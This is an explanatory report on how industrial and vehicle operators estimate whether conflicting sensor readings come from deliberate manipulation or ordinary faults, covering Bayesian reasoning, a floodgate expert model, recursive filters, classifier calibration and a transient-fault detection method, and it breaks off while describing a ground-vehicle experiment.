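# Telling deliberate sensor manipulation from sensor failure: how the probability of an attack is estimated and how far it can be trusted

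## What is being judged when sensors disagree?

Waterworks, power grids, factories and vehicles depend on sensors, which turn physical quantities such as pressure, flow or temperature into numbers that a computer can act on. Those numbers are sometimes wrong because instruments wear out, heat and dust distort them, or, occasionally, somebody falsifies the readings. When a reading conflicts with other readings, or with a model of the process, the plant's operators have to work out what happened, often before anyone has looked at the instrument. There is no settled name for estimating the probability that someone caused the conflict deliberately. Researchers mostly write about distinguishing attacks from faults, or about attribution.

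Suppose the level sensor on a water tank starts to read high. There are four possible explanations. The sensor may have a fault, an accidental defect that makes it report wrong values. The sensor may work properly, but something in the environment, such as heat or dust, may be distorting its measurement. The water may really have risen, perhaps because an operator opened a valve upstream. Or the high reading may be the result of a sensor attack, in which someone deliberately falsifies the value, at the sensor or on its way to the system that uses it.

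Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, staged such an attack on SWaT, a small working treatment plant in Singapore used as a testbed for security research. They intercepted data packets on the plant's network and raised one tank's level-sensor reading to 1100 mm for seven minutes. The controller responded as it would to an oversupply and ran the pump that draws water out of the tank. The real level fell below its low mark while the pump was still running.

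As that example suggests, a false reading inside a control loop soon produces a real change, so the four explanations can overlap. *From Balance to Breach* (2025), a study of grid batteries, adds 0.2 Hz to the frequency measurement that a controller receives. The grid settles at 49.8 Hz because the controller is aiming for a reading of 50 Hz. Anyone looking only at the falsified measurement would see no error.

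Papers classify these causes differently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts environmental interference as one kind of fault. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, keep it separate because a degrading instrument needs a maintenance visit, weather needs compensation or shielding, and manipulation needs an incident response team to isolate the affected part of the network. The separate category suits attribution better, since the cause is named in order to choose the remedy.

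### The shapes of faults and attacks

Every sensor has some noise, a random error that changes from one reading to the next. *Fault Matters* (2019) models a reading as α + βx + η, where x is the true value, α an offset, β a gain factor and η the noise. A perfect instrument would have α = 0, β = 1 and no noise. Most of the common faults depart from that formula.

A bias is a constant α other than zero. A gain error is a β other than one, so the error grows with the quantity measured. Drift is an error that grows gradually over time, through α, β or both. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) cites a data sheet which states that the gain of an electrochemical sensor may drift by up to 5% a year. A noise burst is a period of unusually large η. A stuck value is a reading that stays constant when it should vary. *Tureis* (2026) notes that this constant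 can lie well inside the normal range, where no limit check would catch it.

The physical causes are often mundane. At the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri in December 2005, the pipe holding the level instruments had shifted, so they read below the true water level. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, explain that the pipe was not firmly anchored to the concrete because bolts would have pierced a new liner. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* report describes a failure the same month at a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, where the gauge display on a petrol tank "flatlined" at 03:05 while the tank went on filling.

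Attackers can produce much the same errors. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, write out four families for a network of street counters, and the definitions carry over to other sensors:

- A ramp adds an error a(t) = b · min(1, (t − t₀)/ρ), which starts at time t₀ and climbs in a straight line to its full size b over ρ time steps.
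- Scaling multiplies the true reading by a factor γ other than one.
- A replay attack substitutes y(t − τ), a genuine reading from τ steps earlier, for the current one.
- A coordinated attack changes several sensors together so that they still agree. For the counters, this means inventing a pattern of pedestrian flow and altering every compromised counter to match it.

A simple bias attack adds a constant offset to a sensor's readings. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) treats it as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker chooses the most damaging final offset that can be reached without triggering the detector, along with the transient leading up to it. A well-designed bias attack may therefore begin like a ramp.

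Setting the two lists side by side gives several pairs with the same shape.

| Shape of the error | Accidental version | Deliberate version |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Bias | Bias attack |
| Slow growth | Drift | Ramp |
| Multiplication by a factor | Gain error | Scaling |
| One value held | Stuck value | Constant value in place of the live one |
| Extra randomness | Noise burst | Noise injection |

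The bottom two rows are as real as the others. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an attack on SWaT in which the controller receives a constant water level while the tank drains. At Buncefield, the reading also stayed constant, but the tank was filling. *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017) lists noise injection, which adds a bounded random value to each measurement, among its standard attacks on power grids. Replay has no such obvious counterpart among sensor failures, since worn instruments do not repeat last week's noise. A coordinated attack partly resembles common-cause failure, where several sensors fail together by accident because they share a condition or a component.

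The overlap appears in recorded data as well as in formulas. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou, 2020) compares two pressure traces from a water-distribution testbed, one from a deliberate leak and one from a fault that resembled a leak, and observes that a statistical detector would treat them alike. In their simulation of four oil wells, Aljumaily and colleagues drew the sizes of faults and attacks from a single range, so that a drifting sensor and a ramp attack on one sensor are statistically similar by construction.

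### Residuals and redundancy

Nearly all the methods start from the residual, the difference between a reading and the value predicted from a model or from other sensors. For example, a tank has a floor area of 1.5 square metres and holds water to a depth of 800 mm. Flow meters measure 5.0 cubic metres an hour entering and 3.5 leaving. The surplus of 1.5 cubic metres an hour raises the level by a metre an hour, so after six minutes it should have risen 100 mm to 900 mm. The level sensor reads 960 mm, so its residual is +60 mm. If residuals in normal running have a standard deviation of 5 mm, this one is twelve standard deviations from zero, too far for noise to be a credible explanation.

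The calculation needs redundancy, meaning more than one way to determine the same quantity. Here the level can be calculated from the flow meter readings, but a second level sensor would provide a more direct check. If a second sensor read 903 mm, it would agree with the flow calculation to within 3 mm, and the first sensor would be the outlier. With only the two level sensors, an operator would know that one of them was wrong but not which. If both sensors read 960 mm, the operator would instead suspect that water was entering by an unmetered route, that a flow meter was defective, or that an attacker had changed both level readings.

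Real installations use many such relations at once. The oil-well simulation of Aljumaily and colleagues checks 15 instruments against twelve physical relations, including the rule that the flows from the wells must add up to the flow in the shared pipe. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) combines many residuals into one number, z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and Σ is their normal covariance (how much they vary, separately and together). For a single sensor, z is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. In normal operation z averages the number of sensors, so it would average 1 for the tank's one sensor, whose reading of 960 mm gives 144.

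Falsified readings can also distort the predictions used to detect them. The model in Murguia and Ruths is a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate with each reading it receives. A falsified reading therefore shifts the next prediction towards the false value, and a patient attacker can exploit this.

### Detection and attribution

A large residual is enough for detection, which is deciding that something is wrong, but not for attribution, which is deciding what caused it. Murguia and Ruths regard attacks as "induced faults", which is why fault-detection tools can find them. But a detector that responds equally to faults and attacks cannot tell them apart. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis*, therefore hold that detection and attribution need different techniques in principle. With the pedestrian counters of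 Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues, for example, a crowd surge and replayed counter data both look anomalous, but only the replay is an attack.

*High-Fidelity Cyber and Physical Simulation of Water Distribution Systems. II* (Murillo, Taormina and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ambiguity arises in a water network. One controller measures a tank's level and sends it to another, which runs the pump. An attacker on the second controller's network alters the message in transit, and the pump runs at the wrong time. A broken pump or a defective communication link can also make a pump misbehave, and ordinary network congestion can delay or lose the message. Murillo and colleagues conclude that process data alone cannot distinguish an attack from a component failure. This holds for the matching pairs in the table above, but not universally, because some attacks do leave traces in the readings.

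Probabilities show the difference between detection and attribution. Suppose a system assigns 5% to normal operation (including real changes in the process), 45% to a fault, 10% to the environment and 40% to an attack. Detection is then nearly certain, at 95%, but attribution remains uncertain because no single cause has a probability above 45%. The attack probability, here 40%, is the estimated probability that deliberate manipulation explains the disagreement. A system can compute it with Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with how likely each cause was beforehand.

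An attack probability is an estimate of how likely it is that someone falsified the readings deliberately. It does not identify the culprit, which is what "attribution" usually means in computer security, or indicate what the attacker wanted, how the attacker got in or how much damage will follow. The same wrong calibration constant produces identical readings whether a technician entered it by mistake, which is a fault, or to hide a leak, which is an attack. A sensor with a low attack probability may still be broken.

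The cause matters when operators choose a repair. If an attacker altered the tank-level reading on the network, a new sensor will send its readings over the same compromised route. Ahsan and colleagues warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable. Mistaking a fault for an attack can stop a plant unnecessarily. Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 19 security researchers and plant engineers and found that a suspected attack can shut a plant for hours, whereas staff usually handle a suspected fault through maintenance while the process keeps running. Eighteen of the 19 either had adopted no method for telling the two apart or knew of none that was close to robust. The sample is small and dates from 2020, so it is better evidence of the consequences than of current practice.

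### Measuring how good the estimates are

A confusion table compares the true causes with the causes a system assigned. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 time windows and leaves out environmental effects to keep the table small. "Normal" includes real changes in the process.

| True cause | Judged normal | Judged fault | Judged attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 885 | 9 | 6 | 900 |
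| Fault | 10 | 38 | 12 | 60 |
| Attack | 2 | 10 | 28 | 40 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal windows that raise an alarm of any kind. Here it is 15 of 900, or 1.7%. With one window an hour, that is about 0.4 false alarms a day. Aljumaily and colleagues set their alarm for 0.05 a day, or one every twenty days.

Recall for attacks is the share of true attacks that the system labels as attacks, here 28 of 40, or 0.70. Precision is the share of attack labels that are right, here 28 of 46, or 0.61. In the same row, 38 of the 40 attacks raised some alarm, so detection does much better than attribution. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If attacks were a tenth as frequent and error rates stayed the same, there would be about 3 correct attack labels and 18 wrong ones, and precision would drop to roughly 0.13.

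F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. It is 0.65 for both attacks and faults, and 0.98 for normal windows. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the three, is 0.76. Accuracy, the share of all windows judged correctly, is higher, at 95%, because most windows are normal. A system that labelled every window normal would still be 90% accurate.

Those measures all depend on the labels a system assigns. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the scores behind those labels. It is the probability that a random attacked sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three attacked samples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacked sample scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.78. A high AUROC against clean samples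 is evidence only of detection, because evidence of attribution would require attacked samples to outscore faulty ones.

AUROC also ignores the size of the scores. Halving every score would turn a stated 80% into 40% but leave AUROC unchanged. A calibration check would detect the change, because it tests whether events given 80% occur about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by stated probability (Aljumaily and colleagues use ten). It takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a system is 90% sure of its answer in 60 windows and right in 51 of them, a gap of 5 points, and 60% sure in another 40 and right in 20, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Researchers commonly compute ECE on whichever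 cause the system ranks first. Where attacks are rare, most of those first-ranked causes will be "normal", so ECE can be low even when the attack probabilities are badly off.

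## How is the probability of an attack calculated?

The standard tool is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, the probability of a cause before anyone considers the present evidence. It then adjusts the prior by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one cause than under another. For an attack A, a fault F and some evidence E, the rule in odds form is:

P(A | E) / P(F | E) = [P(A) / P(F)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | F)]

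The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds of attack against fault after accounting for the evidence, and the right side is the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If faults cause disagreements five times as often as attacks do, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 5. Evidence that is ten times as probable under an attack as under a fault raises them to 2 to 1.

With three or more possible causes, it is easier to keep a weight for each one. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that cause. At the end, dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probability of each cause.

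### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Several level sensors at a waterworks disagree with the levels calculated from the flow meters, and the operators have already ruled out a real change in the water. They give attack, fault and environment prior weights of 2:5:5. They then notice that the disagreement began abruptly and is confined to sensors that report through one gateway, a device that collects readings and passes them to the control room.

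| | Attack | Fault | Environment | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 2 | 5 | 5 | 17% |
| Probability of an abrupt onset | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | |
| Weight after the abrupt onset | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 36% |
| Probability of confinement to one gateway | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 | |
| Weight after both clues | 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 87.5% |

The abrupt onset is only weak evidence for an attack over a fault, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.3, or 1.7. It is mainly evidence against an environmental cause. The gateway clue provides most of the evidence for an attack over a fault, because it is 14 times as probable under an attack. The absence of a clue also changes the probability of an attack. If the onset had been gradual, the operators would have multiplied the prior weights by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, and the attack probability would have dropped from 17% to 11%.

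If attacks are much rarer at this waterworks, with prior weights of 0.1:5:5, the probability of an attack starts at 1%, and the same two clues raise it only to 26%. A fault is then the most probable cause, at 56%. In both versions, the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack against everything else by 35, which turns odds of 1 to 5 into 7 to 1, but odds of 1 to 100 into only about 1 to 3.

The result also depends on the likelihoods. If this waterworks had unreliable gateways, so that 20% of faults were confined to one gateway instead of 5%, the probability of an attack would fall from 87.5% to 68%.

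### Clues that overlap

Multiplying in one clue after another is correct only if the clues are independent under each cause, meaning that once the cause is known, seeing one clue does not make another more or less likely. Clues from a sensor network often do not meet this condition.

Suppose the operators also notice that all the affected readings changed in the same second. They already know that the trouble is confined to one gateway, and a faulty gateway would probably disturb all its sensors at once. Given what they know, the probability of a simultaneous change might be 0.9 under an attack, 0.8 under a fault and 0.6 under an environmental cause. Multiplying these figures into the table raises the attack probability only slightly, from 87.5% to 89%. If the operators ignored the link between the two clues, they would use the probabilities for a simultaneous change taken alone, which are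 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and would wrongly get 98%.

Raising the probability of an attack from 89% to 98% cuts the chance that there was no attack from 11% to 2%. The gap is wider for the rarer attacks, where treating the clues as independent gives 71% and allowing for their overlap gives 30%. An analyst who cannot estimate the overlap would do better to merge such clues into one ("all the sensors on one gateway changed together") and estimate a single probability for it under each cause.

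### Priors when recorded attacks are scarce

Maintenance records can supply a rough prior for faults, but the prior for attacks is harder to estimate. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*, looked for records from Dutch water infrastructure. Experts in the sector told them there had been few or no attacks, and the owners would not release what data existed on attacks or failures.

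A record of no attacks puts some limit on the prior. If a company has investigated 300 disagreements and found no attacks, the share of disagreements due to attacks is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That assumes its investigators would have recognised an attack, which is doubtful when attacks and faults can look alike. Applying the limit to future disagreements also assumes that attacks won't become more common, but attackers can change their minds.

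Another approach is to ask experts how often they expect an attack. The prior odds compare attacks with accidents as causes of a disagreement, so the expected rate of noticeable attacks has to be divided by the rate of accidental disagreements. For example, one noticeable attack every ten years, at a site with 20 accidental disagreements a year, gives prior odds of 1 to 200.

Equal weights are a poor substitute for an estimate. Giving "attack" and "no attack" 50% each assumes that half of all disagreements are attacks, even though it can feel neutral. With those weights, the evidence in the worked example would give a 97% probability of an attack.

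When the prior is this uncertain, it helps to calculate the value at which the conclusion would change. With a combined likelihood ratio of 35, an attack is more likely than not if its prior is above 1 in 36, or 2.8%. Operators who cannot choose between 0.5% and 1% may still agree that the prior is below 2.8%.

### The floodgate network

Chockalingam and colleagues built a complete model for one problem, a floodgate sensor that is sending incorrect water-level measurements. They used expert judgement because records were lacking. Closing the gate wrongly can delay cargo ships, and opening it wrongly can cause a flood. The model is a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Each variable has a table of probabilities.

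The network has three layers. The middle layer is the problem variable, the major cause of the incorrect measurements, which is either an intentional attack or an accidental technical failure. The top layer contains contributory factors, which are conditions at the site. The bottom layer contains test results, which an operator gathers after noticing the problem. In Bayes' rule, the contributory factors set the prior and the test results supply the likelihood ratios.

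Five contributory factors favour an attack:

- easy physical access to the sensor or its cable
- no verification of the integrity of the sensor's data
- easy access over the network, for instance because the sensor is on Wi-Fi
- software in the sensor
- no updates to the sensor's firmware

Three other factors make a technical failure more likely: a maintenance issue, a lack of shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to severe weather, biological fouling or contact with vessels. The network therefore counts environmental causes as technical failures.

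There are nine test results. Three come from checks outside the sensor: whether a test sensor or redundant sensor is also wrong, whether network traffic is suspicious, and whether other components are behaving abnormally. Four concern the sensor and its cable: a sudden change in the readings, a loss of power, a deteriorated cable, and interference along the cable. The last two are whether cleaning the sensor or recalibrating it restores correct readings.

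Experts supplied both the model's structure and its probabilities. Five people in a workshop and nine in a questionnaire suggested the factors and tests. A later workshop of five reviewed the resulting diagram and asked for no changes. The researchers then asked ten specialists in the safety or security of Dutch water-control systems for the probabilities, telling them that the floodgate's criticality was "very high" and the threat level "substantial". Each specialist answered alone, choosing from verbal and numerical points on a scale or giving a more exact figure. Four of the ten left gaps or gave unusable answers to some questions. The researchers averaged the usable answers, weighting each expert equally.

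#### The DeMorgan model

Eight factors, each present or absent, can occur in 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and a full table would need a probability of attack for every one. The DeMorgan model reduces the work by assuming that each factor acts independently of the others. It needs one parameter for each factor and one more for causes that nobody listed, making nine. Its formula is:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v_L) × ∏(1 − vᵢ)] × ∏(1 − dⱼ)

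The symbol ∏ means "multiply together". The first product covers the attack-favouring factors that are present, where vᵢ is the probability that factor i alone makes an attack the cause. The leak term v_L is the probability of an attack when none of the listed factors is present. The bracket is therefore the probability that at least one factor, listed or unlisted, makes an attack the cause. The last product covers the failure-favouring factors that are present, and each one removes a share dⱼ of that probability.

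The published part of the floodgate table shows how much that last product can lower the probability of an attack. With all five attack-favouring factors present and none of the three failure-favouring ones, the probability is 0.97. Adding only a maintenance issue lowers it to 0.24, and adding all three failure-favouring factors lowers it to 0.02. An attacker could therefore make the model's estimate much lower by choosing a poorly maintained floodgate.

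#### Scenarios

Chockalingam and colleagues work through two scenarios in which an operator notices that the sensor disagrees with a physical water-level scale. In the first, the sensor and cable are hard for outsiders to reach, maintenance is lacking and the site is prone to biological fouling. The cable has deteriorated, and the sensor reads correctly after cleaning. The network gives failure a higher probability than attack. In the second, maintenance is good and the site is sheltered, but an unauthorised person could easily reach the equipment, and a redundant sensor is also wrong. Here the network gives attack the higher probability.

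A smaller network in Chockalingam's 2020 doctoral thesis makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It has four factors, and its parameters are illustrative:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Leak term | v_L = 0.15 |
| Weak physical access control | v = 0.50 |
| No verification of data integrity | v = 0.25 |
| Lack of physical maintenance | d = 0.85 |
| No well-written maintenance procedure | d = 0.50 |

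Suppose both attack-favouring factors are present and maintenance is in order. The formula gives a probability of attack of 1 − 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.68. The operator then enters two test results: there are abnormalities in other locations, and recalibration has not corrected the sensor. The posterior probabilities (those after the evidence) are 0.973 for an attack and 0.027 for a failure. The odds of an attack have risen from about 2 to 1 to about 36 to 1, so the two results together have a likelihood ratio of roughly 17.

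Site conditions can outweigh those tests. If access control were strong but data verification and both kinds of maintenance were lacking, the formula would give (1 − 0.85 × 0.75) × 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.03. The same two test results would then raise the probability of an attack to only about 32%.

#### How far to trust the floodgate network

Nobody has validated the floodgate network on real incidents. Chockalingam and colleagues had no access to a working floodgate or a testbed that resembled one, and they leave open how much confidence an operator should have in the network's results. The expert review covered the diagram but not the probabilities. The ten specialists gave fairly similar answers for most of the five variables whose spread the paper reports. This agreement is reassuring about the questionnaire, but people from the same small field can share the same mistakes. The probabilities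 also apply only to one type of Dutch floodgate at one threat level, although the diagram could be a starting point elsewhere.

The question used to get the d values from experts also does not match how the formula uses their answers. Experts were asked for the probability of a failure when one failure-favouring factor is present and every other factor is in its normal state, but the formula treats the answer as the share of the attack probability to remove. The two are equal only if an attack would otherwise be certain. In the thesis example, the leak term is 0.15, so the probability of a failure is already 0.85 when no factor is present. An expert who answers 0.85 for a lack of maintenance therefore means that it makes no difference, yet the formula cuts the attack probability from 0.15 to 0.02. The floodgate study used the same question, so if its experts took the wording literally, the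 network understates the probability of an attack whenever a failure-favouring factor is present.

The test results can also overlap as clues. Each test result in the network depends only on the problem variable, so the network treats the tests as independent once the cause is known. In practice, a deteriorated cable may also pick up interference or cut the power to the sensor. An operator who entered all three observations would be counting much of the same evidence three times, which would make a failure seem more likely than the evidence supports.

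### A filter that updates with every reading

The floodgate network needs an operator to enter evidence, whereas a recursive filter updates its estimate automatically with each new reading. Forti, Battistelli and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Attack Detection and Secure State Estimation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a filter that estimates both the state of a plant and the probability r that an attack exists. The filter repeats two steps.

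The prediction step allows for an attack starting or stopping since the last reading:

r_new = (1 − r) × p_b + r × p_s

Here p_b is the probability that an attack begins in the next time step, and p_s is the probability that an existing attack continues. The correction step then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading. In the simplest case, it multiplies the odds of an attack by Ψ₁/Ψ₀, where Ψ₁ is the likelihood of the reading if there is an attack and Ψ₀ is its likelihood if there is none. Because the size of the attack is unknown, Ψ₁ is an average over the possible sizes. The filter declares an attack when r exceeds 1/2.

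For example, if p_b = 0.05, p_s = 0.95 and r starts at 1%, the prediction step raises r to 5.9%. If the next reading is ten times as likely under an attack as without one, r rises to 39%, and a second such reading raises it to 87%.

The full version also allows for data packets that an intruder has replaced with fakes. It adds the same amount to the likelihood of a reading with and without an attack, which brings their ratio closer to 1. One wild reading that could be a fake packet therefore changes r less. The probability r covers only what Forti and colleagues call a signal attack, which acts on the plant or its measurements in a way that the model describes. It does not cover fake packets. Since a sensor attack can take either form, r can be lower than the attack probability as defined in this report.

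Forti and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation. In a benchmark system, an attack began at step 150 and lasted 200 steps. The filter detected it promptly, and r was almost zero outside that interval. They also simulated a small power network with five generators, in which the attacker suddenly raised the demand at two points by 21% and 34%. Across 1,000 runs, the filter again detected the attack quickly, despite fake and missing packets. However, that attack changed the real demand rather than falsifying a reading.

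These results show that r works as an alarm, but not that it is a realistic probability, because the designer tunes p_b and p_s. The power simulation used the same values as the example above, with a time step of 0.01 seconds. Taken literally, these values mean that a new attack begins on average after 0.2 seconds of normal operation and lasts 0.2 seconds. With no readings, r would settle at 50%. If the designer instead expected one attack a year, p_b would be about 3 in ten billion. The filter would then need about ten readings in a row, each ten times as likely under an attack, to cross the threshold that two readings cross in the example. At a hundred readings a second that is still a short delay, but only if the errors in successive readings are independent. A slightly wrong model of the plant would produce the same error repeatedly, and the filter would count each repetition as new evidence.

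The larger limitation for attribution is that the filter has no state for a fault. It compares "attack" with "no attack" and represents an attack as an unknown input of any size. Readings from a sensor with an ordinary bias could fit the attack model better than the no-attack model, which would push r towards 1. Forti and colleagues note that their framework can accommodate several attack models at once. A designer could presumably add a fault model in the same way, but it would help only where faults and attacks produce different readings.

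### Trained classifiers and recalibration

A classifier can estimate the probability of an attack without explicit likelihoods. Developers train it on examples with known causes, and it learns to turn features of a disagreement, such as its speed and the sensors involved, into a score for each cause. The scores usually add up to 1 and look like probabilities, but they are often too close to 0 or 1, so developers recalibrate them on labelled examples held out of training.

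The simplest method replaces a score with the frequency observed among similar scores. If 140 of 200 held-out examples with an attack score near 0.9 were really attacks, a new score of 0.9 becomes 0.7. This method needs many examples. Temperature scaling needs fewer because it adjusts only one number, T. It raises every score to the power 1/T and divides each result by their sum. Developers choose the T that makes the true causes of the held-out examples as probable as possible. Suppose the scores for attack, fault and environment are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the best T is 2. Taking square roots and dividing by their sum gives 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The order of the causes stays the same, but the probability of an attack falls from 0.90 to 0.69.

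Recalibrated probabilities still depend on a prior, which is set by the mix of causes in the examples. Developers often include equal numbers of each cause so that the classifier sees enough attacks. To use its results at a real site, they should multiply each probability by the ratio of that cause's prior at the site to its share of the examples, then divide each product by the sum of the products. If the examples were equally divided, the 69% for an attack becomes 47% with the prior weights of 2:5:5 from the worked example, and 4% with 0.1:5:5. A fault can therefore be more likely than an attack even when the classifier's original score for an attack was 0.90.

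The correction assumes that each cause looks the same at the site as in the examples, which may be nearly true for faults. But attack examples usually come from a testbed or a simulation, like the oil wells of Aljumaily and colleagues, and a real attacker may do something that neither includes. Recalibrating on more simulated attacks cannot reveal this error, so the calibration has to be measured on attacks that the developers did not design.

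## What does the timing of the disagreement show?

The worked example used invented likelihoods, and the floodgate network relied on experts. For timing, operators often have better evidence, because a plant's own records show how suddenly sensor errors usually begin, how fast they grow, how long they last and how often they return. These records help estimate only how likely the observed timing is if a sensor has failed. The likelihood ratio also depends on how an attacker would time an attack, which remains a matter of judgement.

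### The main clues

**Abrupt onset.** When an attacker replaces readings on the network, the error can appear between one reading and the next. Wear and weather usually act more slowly, so an abrupt onset counts against drift and most environmental causes. It can also rule out a real change. The tank in the earlier example has a floor of 1.5 square metres, so a 100 mm rise takes 150 litres of water, and its inlet supplies only 1.4 litres a second. A 100 mm rise between two readings a second apart therefore cannot be real. But an abrupt onset is weak evidence for an attack over a sudden fault, because a loose wire, a failed power supply or a mistyped calibration constant also produces a step. An attacker can also introduce the error gradually, as in the ramp attack.

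**Rate of growth.** The electrochemical sensor mentioned earlier may drift by up to 5% a year. If its error reached 5% within an hour, it would be growing almost 9,000 times as fast, which ordinary ageing would explain poorly. An attacker who wants a result this week usually cannot wait for a natural rate of drift. But sunshine on a sensor's housing or sludge on a probe can also shift a reading within hours, and a patient attacker can copy a sensor's normal drift exactly. Measuring a slow drift in a noisy signal also takes time, which is one reason attribution can improve if operators wait, say, six hours before judging.

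Very brief errors usually have innocent causes. GPS receivers lose satellite signals in tunnels, tyres slip, and congested networks deliver readings late. An attacker generally has to keep up the deception until the plant responds, which took seven minutes in the SWaT attack that Goh and colleagues staged. A long error is therefore more suspicious than a short one, but a broken sensor can also cause a long error.

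**Recurrence.** Errors that return on a schedule point to a cause with the same schedule, such as the afternoon sun, the tide or a nearby motor. If errors return after a technician has replaced the sensor, a defect in the old sensor becomes less likely and a cause further along the signal's route becomes more likely. That cause could be an attacker or a corroded connector that the technician left in place.

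**Timing that would suit an attacker.** Attackers can choose when to act, but most faults begin regardless of what a false reading would achieve. Suppose a false level reading would do real harm during only 2% of the year. A fault unrelated to those periods has a 2% chance of beginning in one. If half of all attacks would begin in one, a disagreement that begins then is 25 times as likely under an attack as under such a fault, which is a likelihood ratio of 25.

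That figure is easy to overstate. Start-ups, storms and peak demand attract attackers, but they also strain instruments. If 10% of faults begin at such moments, the ratio drops to 5. Analysts may also choose which events matter after seeing when the error began. If there are ten kinds of event, each independently covering a random 2% of the time, an unrelated fault has an 18% chance of coinciding with at least one. Listing the relevant events in advance avoids this problem.

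Some faults also become visible only when the reading matters. A stuck gauge on an idle tank shows no error until the level should change. The gauge reading at Buncefield stopped changing while petrol was flowing into the tank, which was about as dangerous a time as an attacker could have chosen.

### The transient fault model

Researchers have turned duration into the most exact rule of any clue. In *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) wanted to stop a vehicle from distrusting a sensor after one bad reading. An older method gives each sensor an interval of possible true values, finds the range that enough of these intervals share, and flags any sensor whose interval misses that range. In their example with four sensors, this method flags a different sensor in each of three rounds, although each flagged sensor has given only one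 bad reading.

Their alternative describes each sensor by an error bound ε, a window of w readings and an allowance of e faulty readings. A reading y of a true value θ is faulty when |y − θ| > ε. Up to e faulty readings in any w consecutive ones count as transient faults, but a sensor that gives more has broken its model.

Nobody knows θ while the vehicle is moving, so the method compares sensors in pairs. If the readings of sensors i and j differ by more than ε_i + ε_j, no single true value can lie within both error bounds, so at least one reading must be faulty. Park and colleagues call this a weak inconsistency. If more than e_i + e_j weak inconsistencies occur within the shorter of the two sensors' windows, the pair has a strong inconsistency, which means that at least one of the two sensors has violated its model.

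The reasoning is a matter of counting. Every weak inconsistency requires at least one faulty reading from one sensor or the other. The shorter window fits inside both sensors' own windows, so two sensors that kept to their models could produce at most e_i + e_j faulty readings in it between them. One more disagreement than that is impossible unless a sensor has exceeded its allowance. (The published proof says that one sensor must have "at least" e faulty readings, which a healthy sensor could have. The argument needs "more than" e, and the count does establish that.)

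In this invented example, two speed sensors, A and B, each have ε = 0.2 m/s, e = 1 and w = 3, and the true speed is 1.0 m/s. The sensors disagree when their readings are more than 0.4 m/s apart. An alarm requires more than two disagreements in three readings, so they must disagree on all three.

| Reading | A (m/s) | B (m/s) | Disagreement? | Disagreements in last three readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
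| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | No | 2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Yes | 2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | Yes | 2 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Yes | 3: alarm |

One slip by A and one by B explain readings 2 and 3, so there is no alarm. Sensor A breaks its model at reading 6, its second faulty reading in a row, but the alarm comes one reading later because the count allows for a slip by B. An attacker could exploit this by falsifying two of every three readings from A. If B stayed accurate, the count would never pass two.

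The allowances must also be small compared with the windows. If e_i + e_j equals or exceeds the shorter window, that pair of sensors can never raise an alarm, even if they disagree at every reading.

An alarm from one pair of sensors does not show which sensor caused it. To identify that sensor, the method assumes that at most *a* sensors are attacked. A sensor that is strongly inconsistent with more than *a* other sensors must have violated its own model, because otherwise all of those others would have violated theirs, exceeding the assumed maximum. With three sensors and *a* = 1, the method identifies the sensor that is strongly inconsistent with both of the others.

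### The LandShark experiment

Park and colleagues tried the method on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle that can derive its speed from a left wheel encoder, a right wheel encoder or GPS. They first drove it in straight lines at 1 m/s over grass, asphalt and snow, collecting 2,400 readings from each sensor at ten per second. The tyres sometimes slipped in the snow, which caused real transient faults.

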